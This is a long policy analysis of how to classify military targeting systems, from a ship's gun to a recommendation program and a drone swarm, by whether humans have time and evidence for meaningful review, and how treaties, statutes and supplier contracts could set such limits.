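The questions are about a check before each attack, not continuous control. According to the defence site War on the Rocks, talk of a "loop" falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. For example, an artillery crew cannot call back a shell. But someone chose where it would land, so the official can ask how well anyone checked that choice.

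An alternative is to score each system. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that selects and attacks computer systems by itself. It rates from 0 to 1 how well the deploying state understands the weapon (*U*), can predict its actions (*P*) and can override it (*O*), how much time the state has to intervene (*T*), and how well it can audit the weapon afterwards (*A*). The score is 0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*, and in the paper's main example a weapon needs 0.875 to pass.

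A score makes systems easy to compare, but it can let strengths hide a disqualifying weakness. A weapon with zero for time and full marks for everything else would score 0.90 and pass, even though nobody could intervene before the damage was irreversible. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge this problem using the example of a weapon with a weak override, and say that an assessor must also check each rating separately. In the six-question procedure, a good answer to one question never makes up for a failure on another.

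The flow chart in the Pentagon's autonomy directive also uses successive questions, but it is meant to decide which weapons need senior approval. A new weapon that its users intend to operate only semi-autonomously exits the chart at the first box, without anyone asking how long the operator has for each approval.

### Results for the four cases

The four cases below are invented, and their numbers are round. The third appears twice because its class depends on the workload.

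| Question | Ship's gun | Radar-seeking munition | Program, 20 recommendations a day | Program, 800 a day | Drone swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target? | The gun | The munition | An officer, from the program's list | An officer, from the program's list | The drones |
| Does the output lead to force? | Yes | Yes | Yes, after approval | Yes, after approval | Yes |
| Is there enough time? | Not for a full check | Nobody receives a request | Yes | No | No |
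| Can reviewers detect errors? | Only obvious ones | Not after launch | Yes | Seldom | Seldom |
| What if nobody acts? | It fires | It attacks | No attack | No attack | They attack |
| Does the plan cause a failure? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Class | Autonomous | Autonomous | Reviewable decision support | Autonomy-enabling | Autonomous |

### A ship's gun with 29 seconds

A ship's radar detects a missile 20 km away. At 700 metres per second, the missile will arrive in about 29 seconds. The ship's gun, which is in automatic mode, is autonomous because it picks out approaching objects by fixed rules and fires unless the crew stops it.

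The crew has less than 29 seconds to stop a mistake. If the gun must open fire when the missile is 3 km away, the crew has about 24 seconds, or about 19 if the radar needs five seconds to establish a track. More reviewers would not help, because they would all have the same 19 seconds. A crew member with a separate speed reading could still catch a gross error, such as mistaking an airliner for a missile, since 700 metres per second is far faster than any airliner in service. A fast friendly fighter would be much harder to tell from a missile.

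Switching the gun to manual mode would not necessarily improve the review. An operator would have to press a key to fire, so the gun would no longer be autonomous. But if a proper check takes a minute, the operator would have to approve without checking properly, and the gun would become autonomy-enabling. The main difference is that the gun would not fire if the operator hesitated, which would spare a friendly aircraft but might let a real missile destroy the ship.

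The crew can do more useful work before the missile appears. They can set the gun's firing rules, keep friendly aircraft out of a sector and decide when automatic mode is justified. They can spend hours on these decisions, and the captain can ask for advice.

The gun could qualify for the U.S. Department of Defense's exemption for supervised defensive weapons if the crew can stop it in time, and an exercise could test whether 19 seconds is enough. The gun might also count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the Geneva text adopted in September. Lundgren and Wood criticise that text as too broad because many weapons designed only to hit objects can cause deaths, for instance when debris falls on inhabited areas.

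### A munition that searches for six hours

In the second case, staff choose an area and launch a munition that circles for up to six hours and dives on the first enemy radar it detects. The munition is autonomous because nobody approves the particular radar, even though six hours would be ample time for a review.

The long flight also makes the checks before launch less reliable. Staff may have confirmed that the area contained no civilian radar with similar signals, but that information could be nearly six hours old when the munition attacks. If an airport switches on a new radar in the fifth hour, only the munition's recognition software can prevent an attack on it.

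The designers could change the munition's class by having it send a reviewer an image and the position of each radar it finds, then wait for approval. If each check takes 20 minutes, one reviewer could complete up to 18 in six hours. As long as the image lets the reviewer spot a wrong target, the munition's targeting function would be reviewable decision support, even though the munition itself is still a weapon. The force would lose some targets, because a radar crew can switch off the radar and drive away within 20 minutes.

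The new class would depend on what the munition does when an enemy jams its data link. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be unable to select new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version has no such clause, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies the limit. Jamming is so common in war that planners can't treat it as an accident, so the munition is autonomous if it goes back to searching for targets by itself when the link fails and the force plans to use it that way.

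### One program with two workloads

A headquarters uses a program that recommends buildings to attack. Five reviewers each work eight hours a day, and a proper check takes an hour, so they can complete at most 40 checks a day. They can see the original images, consult other intelligence and refuse any recommendation. If they do not respond to a recommendation, the attack does not go ahead.

The reviewers spend 20 hours a day on 20 recommendations and have another 20 hours for breaks, busy periods and second opinions. If exercises with planted errors show that the reviewers catch most mistakes, the program is reviewable decision support.

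At 800 recommendations a day, the five reviewers would need 800 hours to check every one properly. By the throughput formula, they have three minutes for each recommendation, one-twentieth of the time a check requires. The headquarters would need 100 reviewers. If it keeps five and expects them to answer all 800, the plan makes proper review impossible, and the program is autonomy-enabling.

The number of errors that get past review grows faster than the workload. Suppose the program is wrong 5 percent of the time, and reviewers stop 80 percent of errors in a one-hour check but only 10 percent in a three-minute check. With 20 recommendations a day and one-hour checks, one recommendation is wrong each day, and a wrong one gets through about every five days. With 800 a day and three-minute checks, 40 are wrong and 36 get through each day, so a workload 40 times as large lets through 180 times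 as many errors.

Even with a high number of recommendations, the program is still reviewable decision support if the headquarters attacks only the targets that its reviewers have checked and drops the other 760. To classify the program, an official therefore needs to find out what the staff do with recommendations that nobody has had time to check.

### Fifty attacks and one veto

In the last case, a drone swarm finds 50 vehicles that match a target description. One operator has five minutes to veto any of the attacks, and the drones fire on every vehicle the operator doesn't veto. The swarm is autonomous because the drones selected the vehicles and need no approval to fire.

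The operator has an average of six seconds for each vehicle. If a proper check takes a minute, the operator can check five and the other 45 attacks go ahead unchecked. The timing may be worse if the drones attack one at a time, six seconds apart, because the first vehicle may be hit before the operator has looked at the second.

A button that cancels all 50 attacks would help, since one obvious mistake would justify pressing it. It might also allow the Pentagon to class the swarm as operator-supervised, since that category does not require a review of each target. But an operator who sees nothing wrong in the first five vehicles has learned little about the other 45. The Modern War Institute article on machine-speed operations warns that supervision of this kind becomes "a formality the enemy can plan around". An enemy could, for example, use up the operator's five minutes with decoys.

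If the designers reverse the default so that each attack needs the operator's approval, the swarm is no longer autonomous. It becomes autonomy-enabling if commanders still expect 50 approvals in five minutes. Its targeting function can count as reviewable decision support if commanders accept that the operator will approve attacks only on vehicles he or she has properly checked. At most five attacks would then go ahead, and many commanders would see little point in sending 50 drones for so few.

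The result would also be different if people had chosen the 50 vehicles one by one before launch and the drones only followed them. The swarm would not be autonomous, because a person would have selected each target. The five-minute veto would be a final check, and the official would apply the time and error tests to both the earlier selection and the veto.

### Classifying a system or its use

The two versions of the third case use identical software but fall into different classes, so an official cannot classify a system by examining its software alone. The official needs to classify the system in planned use, which includes the software, the reviewers, their hours, the expected number of recommendations and the rules for approving them.

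Including people in the system has some precedent. Lundgren and Wood note that NATO's agreed definition of a weapon system covers personnel as well as equipment, materials and services.

Lundgren and Wood nevertheless have a good objection to classifying by use. If an insurgent removes a driverless car's crash-avoidance software and rams the car into a military gate, Lundgren and Wood would say that the car is "being used as" an autonomous weapon, not that it is one. Without this distinction, legal rules about weapons could spread to civilian products or fail to cover the weapons they were meant for. By the same reasoning, the program in the third case is not autonomy-enabling in itself, although one of the two headquarters uses it in an autonomy-enabling way.

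This objection is right about the wording, and an official can address it by always stating the use alongside the label. A record might state that the program is "autonomy-enabling as planned for this headquarters, with five reviewers and 800 recommendations a day". This wording is clumsy, but it shows what would have to change.

Some decisions are harder because they concern a product before anyone has planned how to use it. A ministry deciding whether to let a company export the program cannot know how many reviewers the buyer will employ. But it can record features such as how many recommendations the program can make a day, whether it displays the original evidence, and whether a customer can change the default from consent to veto. These facts indicate how easily a buyer could misuse the program, but they do not determine its class.

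### Objections to a class based on review

Officials may disagree about how long a check takes, and some critics will call the thresholds arbitrary for that reason. In the third case, estimates of 45 and 75 minutes lead to the same result. The five reviewers can handle 20 recommendations a day if each check takes two hours or less, but they can handle 800 only if each takes three minutes or less. With 45 recommendations a day, however, the program passes if a check takes 45 minutes and fails if it takes an hour. An official should call such a case borderline and ask for more evidence.

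Nayak and colleagues also found that disagreement about the ratings changes the result in close cases but not in clear ones. The highest-scoring real cyber operation would still fall short if every rating were 0.2 higher. Their hypothetical well-controlled system scored 0.91 against the threshold of 0.875, but it would fail if each rating were 0.05 lower. They conclude that a system designed to sit just above a threshold will be "just below it under a different hand". A regulator also has to decide what share of errors reviewers must catch, which is a political choice about acceptable risk that experiments can't settle.

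Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because armed forces rarely publish the figures on review time and missed errors that the procedure requires. An official inside the ministry can demand these figures and refuse to call a system reviewable until they arrive, but a journalist or a foreign government cannot.

Outsiders should record missing information as unknown and state which classes are still possible, rather than assume the worst. For most targeting software now in service, the procedure will therefore give them questions to put to the government rather than an answer. Nayak and colleagues instead give the lowest rating wherever public reports lack information. They describe this as a bias against their own finding that no known operation had adequate human control, but low ratings make that finding easier to reach. The finding's wide margin offers some protection against this bias.

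More openness would reduce the problem. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the United States to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent and to limit waivers. A ministry could also record its reasons for classifying each targeting program as it did and show the record to a parliamentary committee with security clearance.

An armed force could also add reviewers for show. In the third case, it could bring in 95 clerks so that it has enough reviewers on paper. If the clerks are trained, see the evidence and can refuse, the program should get the better classification. If they only confirm that a label matches a set of coordinates, they will miss planted errors and fail the fourth question. The force could also declare that a check takes three minutes. To prevent this, the official should use exercises to find the shortest time in which trained reviewers still catch the required share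 of errors, and set the length of a check to that. The force could still coach its staff for the exercises, so some of the planted errors should arrive unannounced during ordinary work.

Even an honest classification can become inaccurate in wartime, because reviewers may be killed or reassigned and the number of recommendations can jump within hours. The official can partly prepare for this by classifying the system as it would be used on the busiest day the force plans for, and by attaching conditions such as at least five reviewers on duty and no more than 40 approvals a day. A commander who breaks these conditions is no longer using the system as it was classified.

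The Pentagon already requires a new review when an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Its list does not include staffing or the number of decisions per hour, but it should for targeting software.

Human Rights Watch (2026) asked negotiators in Geneva to keep two safeguards that matter when a system's class can change during use: an assurance that only a human can change its targets and mission parameters, and an ability to deactivate it. The first would stop a swarm from turning an attack on one tank formation into a general search for tanks. But it would not stop a commander from making the same change, and no committee can reconvene during a battle to reclassify the swarm. The plan therefore has to specify in advance what happens when a limit is exceeded, and the safest rule is that unchecked recommendations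 wait or expire. The procedure cannot prevent a commander under fire from ignoring that rule, though the violation would be visible in the records afterwards.

Finally, the ship's gun should not be called reviewable just because its crew has a good reason for lacking time to review an attack. Defenders of the gun could object that its purpose is speed and that it would be useless if it waited for a full check, so it seems unfair to fault the crew. They would be right about the gun, but the crew would still lack the time. In *Hands on the Trigger*, the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions that make autonomy necessary are also the ones in which automation bias is strongest and a human fail-safe is "structurally absent".

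The gun and the swarm are in the same class, even though the gun shoots at missiles near a ship and the swarm shoots at vehicles that might contain civilians. This is a limitation of having only three classes. The official should add the type of target, the area, the duration and whether the use is defensive. The force could also treat the two differently in practice. The Modern War Institute article recommends that a system hand the decision to a person whenever its data become less trustworthy. The gun could fire automatically at a fast, low-flying object but hold fire if the object answers a friendly identification signal.

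### Classification and permissibility

The three classes do not indicate whether a system is lawful. If five reviewers each spent an hour confirming that a building was a working hospital full of patients and then approved an attack on it, their review would be meaningful, but the attack would probably be a war crime. The ship's gun gets hardly any review during an engagement, but shooting down a missile over open sea is among the easiest uses of force to justify.

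The label "autonomy-enabling" is harder to keep neutral because it implies that something is wrong. It means that reviewers are unlikely to stop errors. Whether an attack is also illegal depends on the target, who is nearby and what other precautions were feasible. Mistakes may waste only ammunition if all 800 recommendations concern uncrewed drones parked in an empty desert. But if the recommendations concern flats in a city, a force that allows three minutes for each will struggle to show that it did everything feasible to verify its targets.

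Nayak and colleagues build more of the law into their test. Their threshold is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/*R*), where π is the highest chance that any of the weapon's targets is civilian and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With *R* at 15, the threshold rises from 0.875 when π is 0.85 to 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. It is sensible to demand more control where civilians are more likely to suffer, but under this formula a weapon with perfect ratings would pass even against a target that is certainly civilian. The law forbids attacking such a target no matter how well the weapon is controlled. Nayak and colleagues say that passing the test does not prove that a weapon complies with the law, and that no court has adopted the ratio of 15.

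Governments also separate the two matters. The Pentagon's directive bans none of these systems outright, so the United States could field the gun, the munition and the swarm if each got the approvals it needed and passed legal review. In Geneva, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understands that the September report does not preclude autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits that a human has authorised in advance. That would cover the gun and perhaps the munition, since people authorised its search area. Other governments have not necessarily accepted Türkiye's reading.

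## Writing the line into treaties, laws and contracts

A classification has practical consequences only if a treaty, law or contract attaches a duty to it, and a heavier duty usually requires a narrower category. Suppose two headquarters use the same program to recommend buildings for attack, and each has five reviewers. The reviewers at the first receive 20 recommendations a day, which they can check properly, while those at the second receive 800. A ban on such programs would stop both headquarters from using it. A duty to record review times would add little work at the first and would show that reviewers at the second have too little time to check each recommendation.

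| Duty | Category it could apply to | Cost if the category is too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Record recommendations, refusals and review times | All software that ranks or recommends targets | Extra paperwork |
| Show reviewers the evidence, and drop any attack that nobody approves | Software whose output a person must approve before an attack | Slower attacks and some missed targets |
| Obtain senior approval | Autonomous weapons and autonomy-enabling uses of software | Delays for harmless systems |
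| Stop using the system | Weapons whose effects nobody can limit, or weapons that hunt people | Loss of useful defences, and governments that refuse to sign |

A government could adopt all four, but the negotiators in Geneva wrote nearly all the duties for a single category, lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

### Control provisions in the Geneva report

A week after the expert group adopted its report in September 2026, its Chair summarised the report for the committee preparing the Review Conference, where governments would decide what to do with it. According to the United Nations transcript, the report includes a requirement for control and human judgement and describes how people exercise them. It also lists measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

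The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) places the July draft's prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34, human judgement and control in paragraph 36, and testing and reliability in paragraphs 38 and 39. Some paragraph numbers changed. The clause on predictability was 39(c) in July, but a delegate in a United Nations transcript discusses it as 40(c). The wording changed too, and Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Lawyers should therefore take the numbers and wording from the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, not from statements about the drafts.

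**Anticipating and limiting effects.** Paragraph 32 of the July draft prohibited the use of LAWS if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. This could rule out a munition that searches for six hours over an area where its users don't know which civilian radars might switch on. The rule would do less to address hurried supervision. For example, a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over open sea may have quite predictable effects, even though its crew has only 19 seconds to stop a mistake.

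The word "anticipated" caused some debate. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation wanted to keep it because it was concerned about how defence staff would put the proposed changes into practice. The word makes the duty achievable, since a commander can be expected to foresee likely effects but not every effect. But a careless commander could use it as an excuse, unless the rule covers effects that a competent commander would have anticipated.

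**Human judgement and control.** The ICRC values paragraph 36 of the July draft because its four subparagraphs set out practical measures. This provision is the most likely to cover hurried review. If one operator has five minutes to veto any of 50 attacks by a drone swarm, a government would struggle to show that the operator exercises judgement over each attack. But it could reply that the commander exercised judgement earlier, by choosing the area and the type of target.

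Word order may also matter. The ICRC writes of "human judgement and control", but Türkiye, speaking hours before the report's adoption, referred to "control and human judgment". A pedantic reader could take the second version to mean that only the judgement has to be human. The delegation that discussed "anticipated" also welcomed an Irish effort to link control and judgement as things a human exercises, so at least some negotiators were aware of this ambiguity.

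**Predictability and explainability.** Under the July draft, LAWS were to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The delegate who discussed 40(c) warned that these words have separate technical meanings, and proposed that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That is a better test than explainability alone, because an engineer might be satisfied with a technical account of a neural network that doesn't help an operator judge whether the truck on the screen is a rocket launcher. Even an explanation that operators can follow may not help much. In one experiment, explanations made people worse at catching the software's mistakes.

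**Testing.** The July draft called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments. A later draft seems to have dropped "realistic" from at least one clause, since the same delegate asked the group to restore it. Without that word, a developer could test a weapon in a simplified simulation. Where operators must review targets quickly, the test workload should be realistic too. Testing an operator with one target every ten minutes reveals little about how they will perform with one every six seconds.

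| Demand | Could it catch hurried review? | Could it catch opaque review? |
|---|---|---|
| People can anticipate and limit the effects | Seldom | Yes, if nobody can tell what the weapon will attack |
| People exercise judgement and control | Yes, unless earlier decisions are enough | Yes, if judgement requires evidence |
| The weapon is predictable and explainable | No | Yes, if the operator can use the explanation |
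| Developers test in realistic conditions | Only if tests include a wartime workload | Only if tests include wrong targets |

These demands apply only to LAWS. They don't cover the program that sends 800 recommendations a day to five reviewers, because an officer approves each target. They also don't cover Maven as US forces reportedly use it.

This gives designers a perverse incentive to change the swarm so that each attack needs the operator's approval. It would then probably no longer be a LAWS, and none of the four demands would apply, even if commanders still expected 50 approvals in five minutes. The change does have some value because the swarm won't attack a vehicle if the operator does nothing. But the rules would stop applying just when they are needed to make the approval meaningful. A government can avoid this, with or without a treaty, by writing regulations that apply the same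 demands to targeting software.

### The ICRC's additions

The ICRC considered the July draft a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty but wanted two additions. The first would prohibit LAWS that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. A target profile is the description that a weapon compares with what its sensors detect. The quoted words closely follow the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

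The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. They endanger civilians as well as wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects but whom a sensor may not distinguish from soldiers who are still fighting. The ICRC also warns that police might use the weapons and criminals might obtain them. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds objects on ethical grounds to algorithms determining life-and-death decisions and says that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology". If machines could reliably recognise surrender, the legal argument would be weaker, but this would not affect the ethical one, which will persuade only governments that already share its moral premise.

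The prohibition would cover weapons designed or used to attack people, so loading a profile of a soldier into an anti-tank drone would violate it. A drone that attacks tanks would remain legal even though tanks have crews, because its profile represents the vehicle.

The second addition would restrict LAWS to targeting objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The December 2025 draft contained this restriction, but it was gone by July.

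This restriction would partly make up for the lack of a late human check. A tank is still a tank six hours after launch, whereas a bus or a house may have changed its use, so a munition limited to tanks depends less on fresh information. A model can still mistake a tractor for a tank, however. The restriction would also stop forces from using LAWS against the pickup trucks and rented buildings from which many armed groups fight, so states at war with such groups would probably oppose it.

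Neither addition covers software whose recommendations an officer approves. A ban on machines that target people would therefore not cover Lavender, the Israeli database that scores people, no matter how little its users checked its output.

### Türkiye's reading

Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law. It does not read them as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It reads "must" as a reminder of obligations each state already has, and states outside Additional Protocol I, such as Türkiye, may have fewer of these. It also said that the text should not require anyone to share source code or training data.

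The Chair thanked the delegate, and nobody replied. That silence makes it harder for other governments to claim later that everyone understood the report as creating new duties, though it does not make Türkiye's reading the group's agreed view. Part of that reading also has a sound basis, because the report is a set of elements for a possible agreement and, unlike a treaty, is not binding.

If Türkiye is right, the report sets no minimum time for review, because existing law sets none. A state would still have to do everything feasible to verify a target. Three minutes might be all that is feasible when missiles are approaching, but it is hard to defend when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow. Türkiye's reading therefore leaves some protection, but lawyers would have to argue about each attack separately. Under a fixed standard, an inspector could object to a roster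 before anyone used it.

Türkiye's reservation about source code also creates a practical problem. Governments can agree that a weapon must be traceable and explainable, but if they need not disclose anything about its software, other governments can hardly check that it is. Inspectors could partly solve this without seeing the code by watching tests with planted errors and measuring how often the crew stops a wrong attack.

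### The November 2026 Review Conference

The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva for a week to decide what should follow the report. In an agreement announced on 21 November, they gave the expert group until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on LAWS. According to JURIST, the group will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and governments will choose between them only after the drafting.

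The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a treaty mandate. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates held informal talks instead. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

| Government or organisation | Position | Reported by |
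|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a binding protocol | JURIST |
| ICRC, with support from the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo | Draft binding rules within a year | NPR |
| France | A "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts | Stanciuc |
| Germany | An "international instrument", not a binding protocol | Stanciuc |
| United States | Five years of talks on optional guidelines | NPR |
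| Russia | Existing law is enough | JURIST |
| Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel | Resisted binding rules | Stanciuc |

The last row relies on two unnamed EU diplomats. Türkiye's position is clear, since it said in September that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Britain took a milder public position that month, asking for a way forward that could win broad support and preserve the consensus.

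Russia's September statement explains its position better than its objections to the agenda do. Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, believes that LAWS can reduce harm in war, and accepts that human control is important for complying with the law. But it wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. A state could then count a six-second approval as control, and other states would have no agreed standard for challenging it.

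The argument for new rules depends on existing law being too vague or incomplete. Austria warned that separate national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another mandate for discussion would settle none of the outstanding issues. Opponents can answer that machines may identify targets more accurately than frightened soldiers do. If that proves true for a particular weapon, it is a good reason not to ban that weapon, but governments need tests to find out, so it is a poor reason to oppose common rules on testing.

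Many states support a binding instrument, though perhaps fewer than its supporters claim. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, but JURIST describes the same 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Under the consensus rule, a larger majority would not have changed the result.

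Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Days earlier, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. The decision is a modest advance on talks without a drafting task, since the group must now produce an instrument of some kind. Humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, as even Russia accepts, so NPR's conclusion that they will stay "unregulated" for two more years is too strong.

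Supporters could also leave the consensus process. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines left it in the 1990s and concluded a treaty without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on autonomous weapons reached this way might discourage states that don't join from using them, but it would not bind the states most involved in developing them.

The instrument's legal form, which is still undecided, affects which systems it can cover. Governments that would refuse a binding rule on targeting software might accept guidelines, which constrain them less. A document like the one France suggested could put a narrow ban in its binding part and recommend review times and evidence for decision-support software in its non-binding part. The reported French proposal does not go that far, and the new mandate concerns LAWS, so someone would have to persuade the group to discuss software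 that leaves the final approval to a person.

### A minimum set by statute

A country can set its own rules without waiting for the talks in Geneva. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that calls the human fail-safe "structurally absent" under battlefield pressure, argues for a statutory minimum of human involvement in the United States. The strongest reason for a statute is that current limits come from Pentagon policy, which officials can change. A presidential memorandum, for example, ordered an update of the whole directive on autonomous weapons. Congress would have to pass a bill to change a statute.

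The advocacy group's own point about fail-safes shows how a badly written statute would fail. If a person cannot catch errors under pressure, a law that merely requires a person to approve each attack will produce approvals and very few refusals. It might even make matters worse by giving commanders a legal box to tick. A useful minimum would have to describe the review. For attacks on targets that software has nominated, it could require that:

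- a trained person examines evidence other than the program's own label or score;
- planned staffing gives that person the time which exercises have shown to be necessary;
- the person can refuse, and no attack goes ahead without an answer;
- the armed force reports its review times and its results on planted errors to Congress, in secret if necessary.

The statute would need an exception for defence against incoming missiles, where no crew could meet these conditions. Drafters should tie the exception to the type of target and the area around the ship or base being defended, because an exception for any "urgent" attack would cover most of the fighting in a war.

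The statute itself would be a poor place for a fixed number of minutes, because the time a proper check takes depends on the type of target and may fall as displays improve. Congress could set the principle and have the Pentagon publish review times for each type of target, though the Pentagon would then be setting the standard for its own work. Reporting the results of planted-error exercises would limit that problem, because reviewers given too little time would miss errors.

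Opponents would say that an enemy could exploit a legally required delay, for instance by moving launchers more often. This is a real drawback for mobile targets, but much less of one for fixed buildings, which staff can examine days before an attack. A president might also argue that Congress has no business telling commanders how to conduct an attack, and it isn't obvious how a court would rule. Reporting duties are easier to defend because they don't restrict how commanders conduct attacks.

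### Limits in suppliers' contracts

Contracts can set limits sooner than treaties or statutes. The Stockholm institute SIPRI describes procurement as the phase when buyers specify how people and machines will interact, in an announcement for a March 2026 briefing listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Buyers can therefore require the software to show the original evidence, or to drop unanswered recommendations by default, before developers write it. Changing either feature after delivery is likely to cost more.

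A supplier can also restrict the buyer. Anthropic tried to do this with its limit on fully autonomous lethal weapons, one of the two limits behind its February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. The wording of that limit matters more to the problem of hurried or opaque review than who won the dispute, which attracted attention as a test of whether a company or a government decides how armed forces use AI.

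The word "fully" leaves room for argument. Under the Pentagon's directive, a swarm that will attack unless an operator vetoes the strike is autonomous, but a buyer could deny that it is *fully* autonomous because the operator is watching. The word "weapons" may not cover a language model that compiles a target list in a headquarters, because the model is not obviously part of the missile that later hits the target.

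Other wording would cover more uses. The table shows how four possible clauses would apply to three uses of a supplier's model: a swarm whose operator can only veto attacks, a program that sends 800 recommendations a day to five reviewers, and the same program with 20 reviewers.

| Contract clause | Swarm with a veto | 800 a day | 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use in fully autonomous lethal weapons | Disputable | Allowed | Allowed |
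| A person must approve each target | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Human control wherever law or policy requires it | Depends on current policy | Depends on current policy | Allowed |
| Each approval needs source evidence and enough time for a proper check | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The third clause adds no requirement of its own, although it sounds strict. The 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so a buyer could comply with the clause and still field the swarm. If the Pentagon loosened its policy, the contract's limits would loosen too. A clause that allows any lawful use has the same weakness.

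Only the fourth clause separates the two workloads, and it is the hardest to enforce. A supplier whose model runs on a classified network may not see the roster or the strikes. The contract could require the software to log how long each file stayed open and let an auditor with security clearance read the logs. The software could also block an approval until the reviewer has opened the evidence, although a hurried reviewer can open a video without watching it.

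A defence ministry has reasonable objections to letting a supplier police the limit alone. It may not want a company to be able to withdraw software during a war, and voters cannot remove a company's directors. The ministry could meet these objections and still keep the limit by writing it into its own requirements and having its own inspectors enforce it. The same rule would then apply to rival suppliers, so a company that insisted on proper review would not lose the contract to one that didn't.

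### Control before the attack

Some governments doubt that a person needs to check each target. In 2025 the Chair of the Geneva talks asked delegates whether humanitarian law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets. He also asked whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. A commander could do this by limiting the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack. The term "meaningful human command", the title of a 2026 paper by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, fits this approach because it focuses on the person who sets the mission rather than the person watching a screen. Hinds told NPR that the commander "remains responsible for making sure that the use of force is lawful".

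Limits set in advance can greatly reduce harm even when nobody reviews individual targets. Suppose a munition searches for rocket launchers and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher. Over a road with 200 civilian vehicles an hour, it will examine 1,200 of them in six hours. If no real launcher appears first and each mistake is independent, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent. If the commander limits the search to half an hour over a track with 20 civilian vehicles an hour, the munition will examine ten, and the chance falls to about 1 percent.

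The calculation requires the commander to know the error rate and the amount of traffic beforehand. It also assumes that errors are random. If the recognition model always mistakes a certain kind of crane lorry for a launcher, and one is parked beside the track, the munition will attack it however short the search is. Limits set in advance therefore work best in places that staff know well and against objects that don't resemble anything else, such as missiles approaching a ship at sea.

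Limits on area and time are much less useful for lists of buildings or people. If a program is wrong about 5 percent of the buildings it recommends, limiting attacks to one district and one night does not make the remaining recommendations more accurate. Of 100 recommended buildings in that district, about five will still be wrong, and someone has to look at each file to find errors such as a former barracks that has become a school.

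A commander can still help the reviewers of such lists by limiting the number of attacks in advance. With a cap of 40 approvals a day, each of five reviewers would have eight buildings to check and an hour for each. The commander would have to set the cap before the first list arrives and keep to it even when the program produces 800 names. This is a decision about how fast to fight the war, which a reviewer cannot make.
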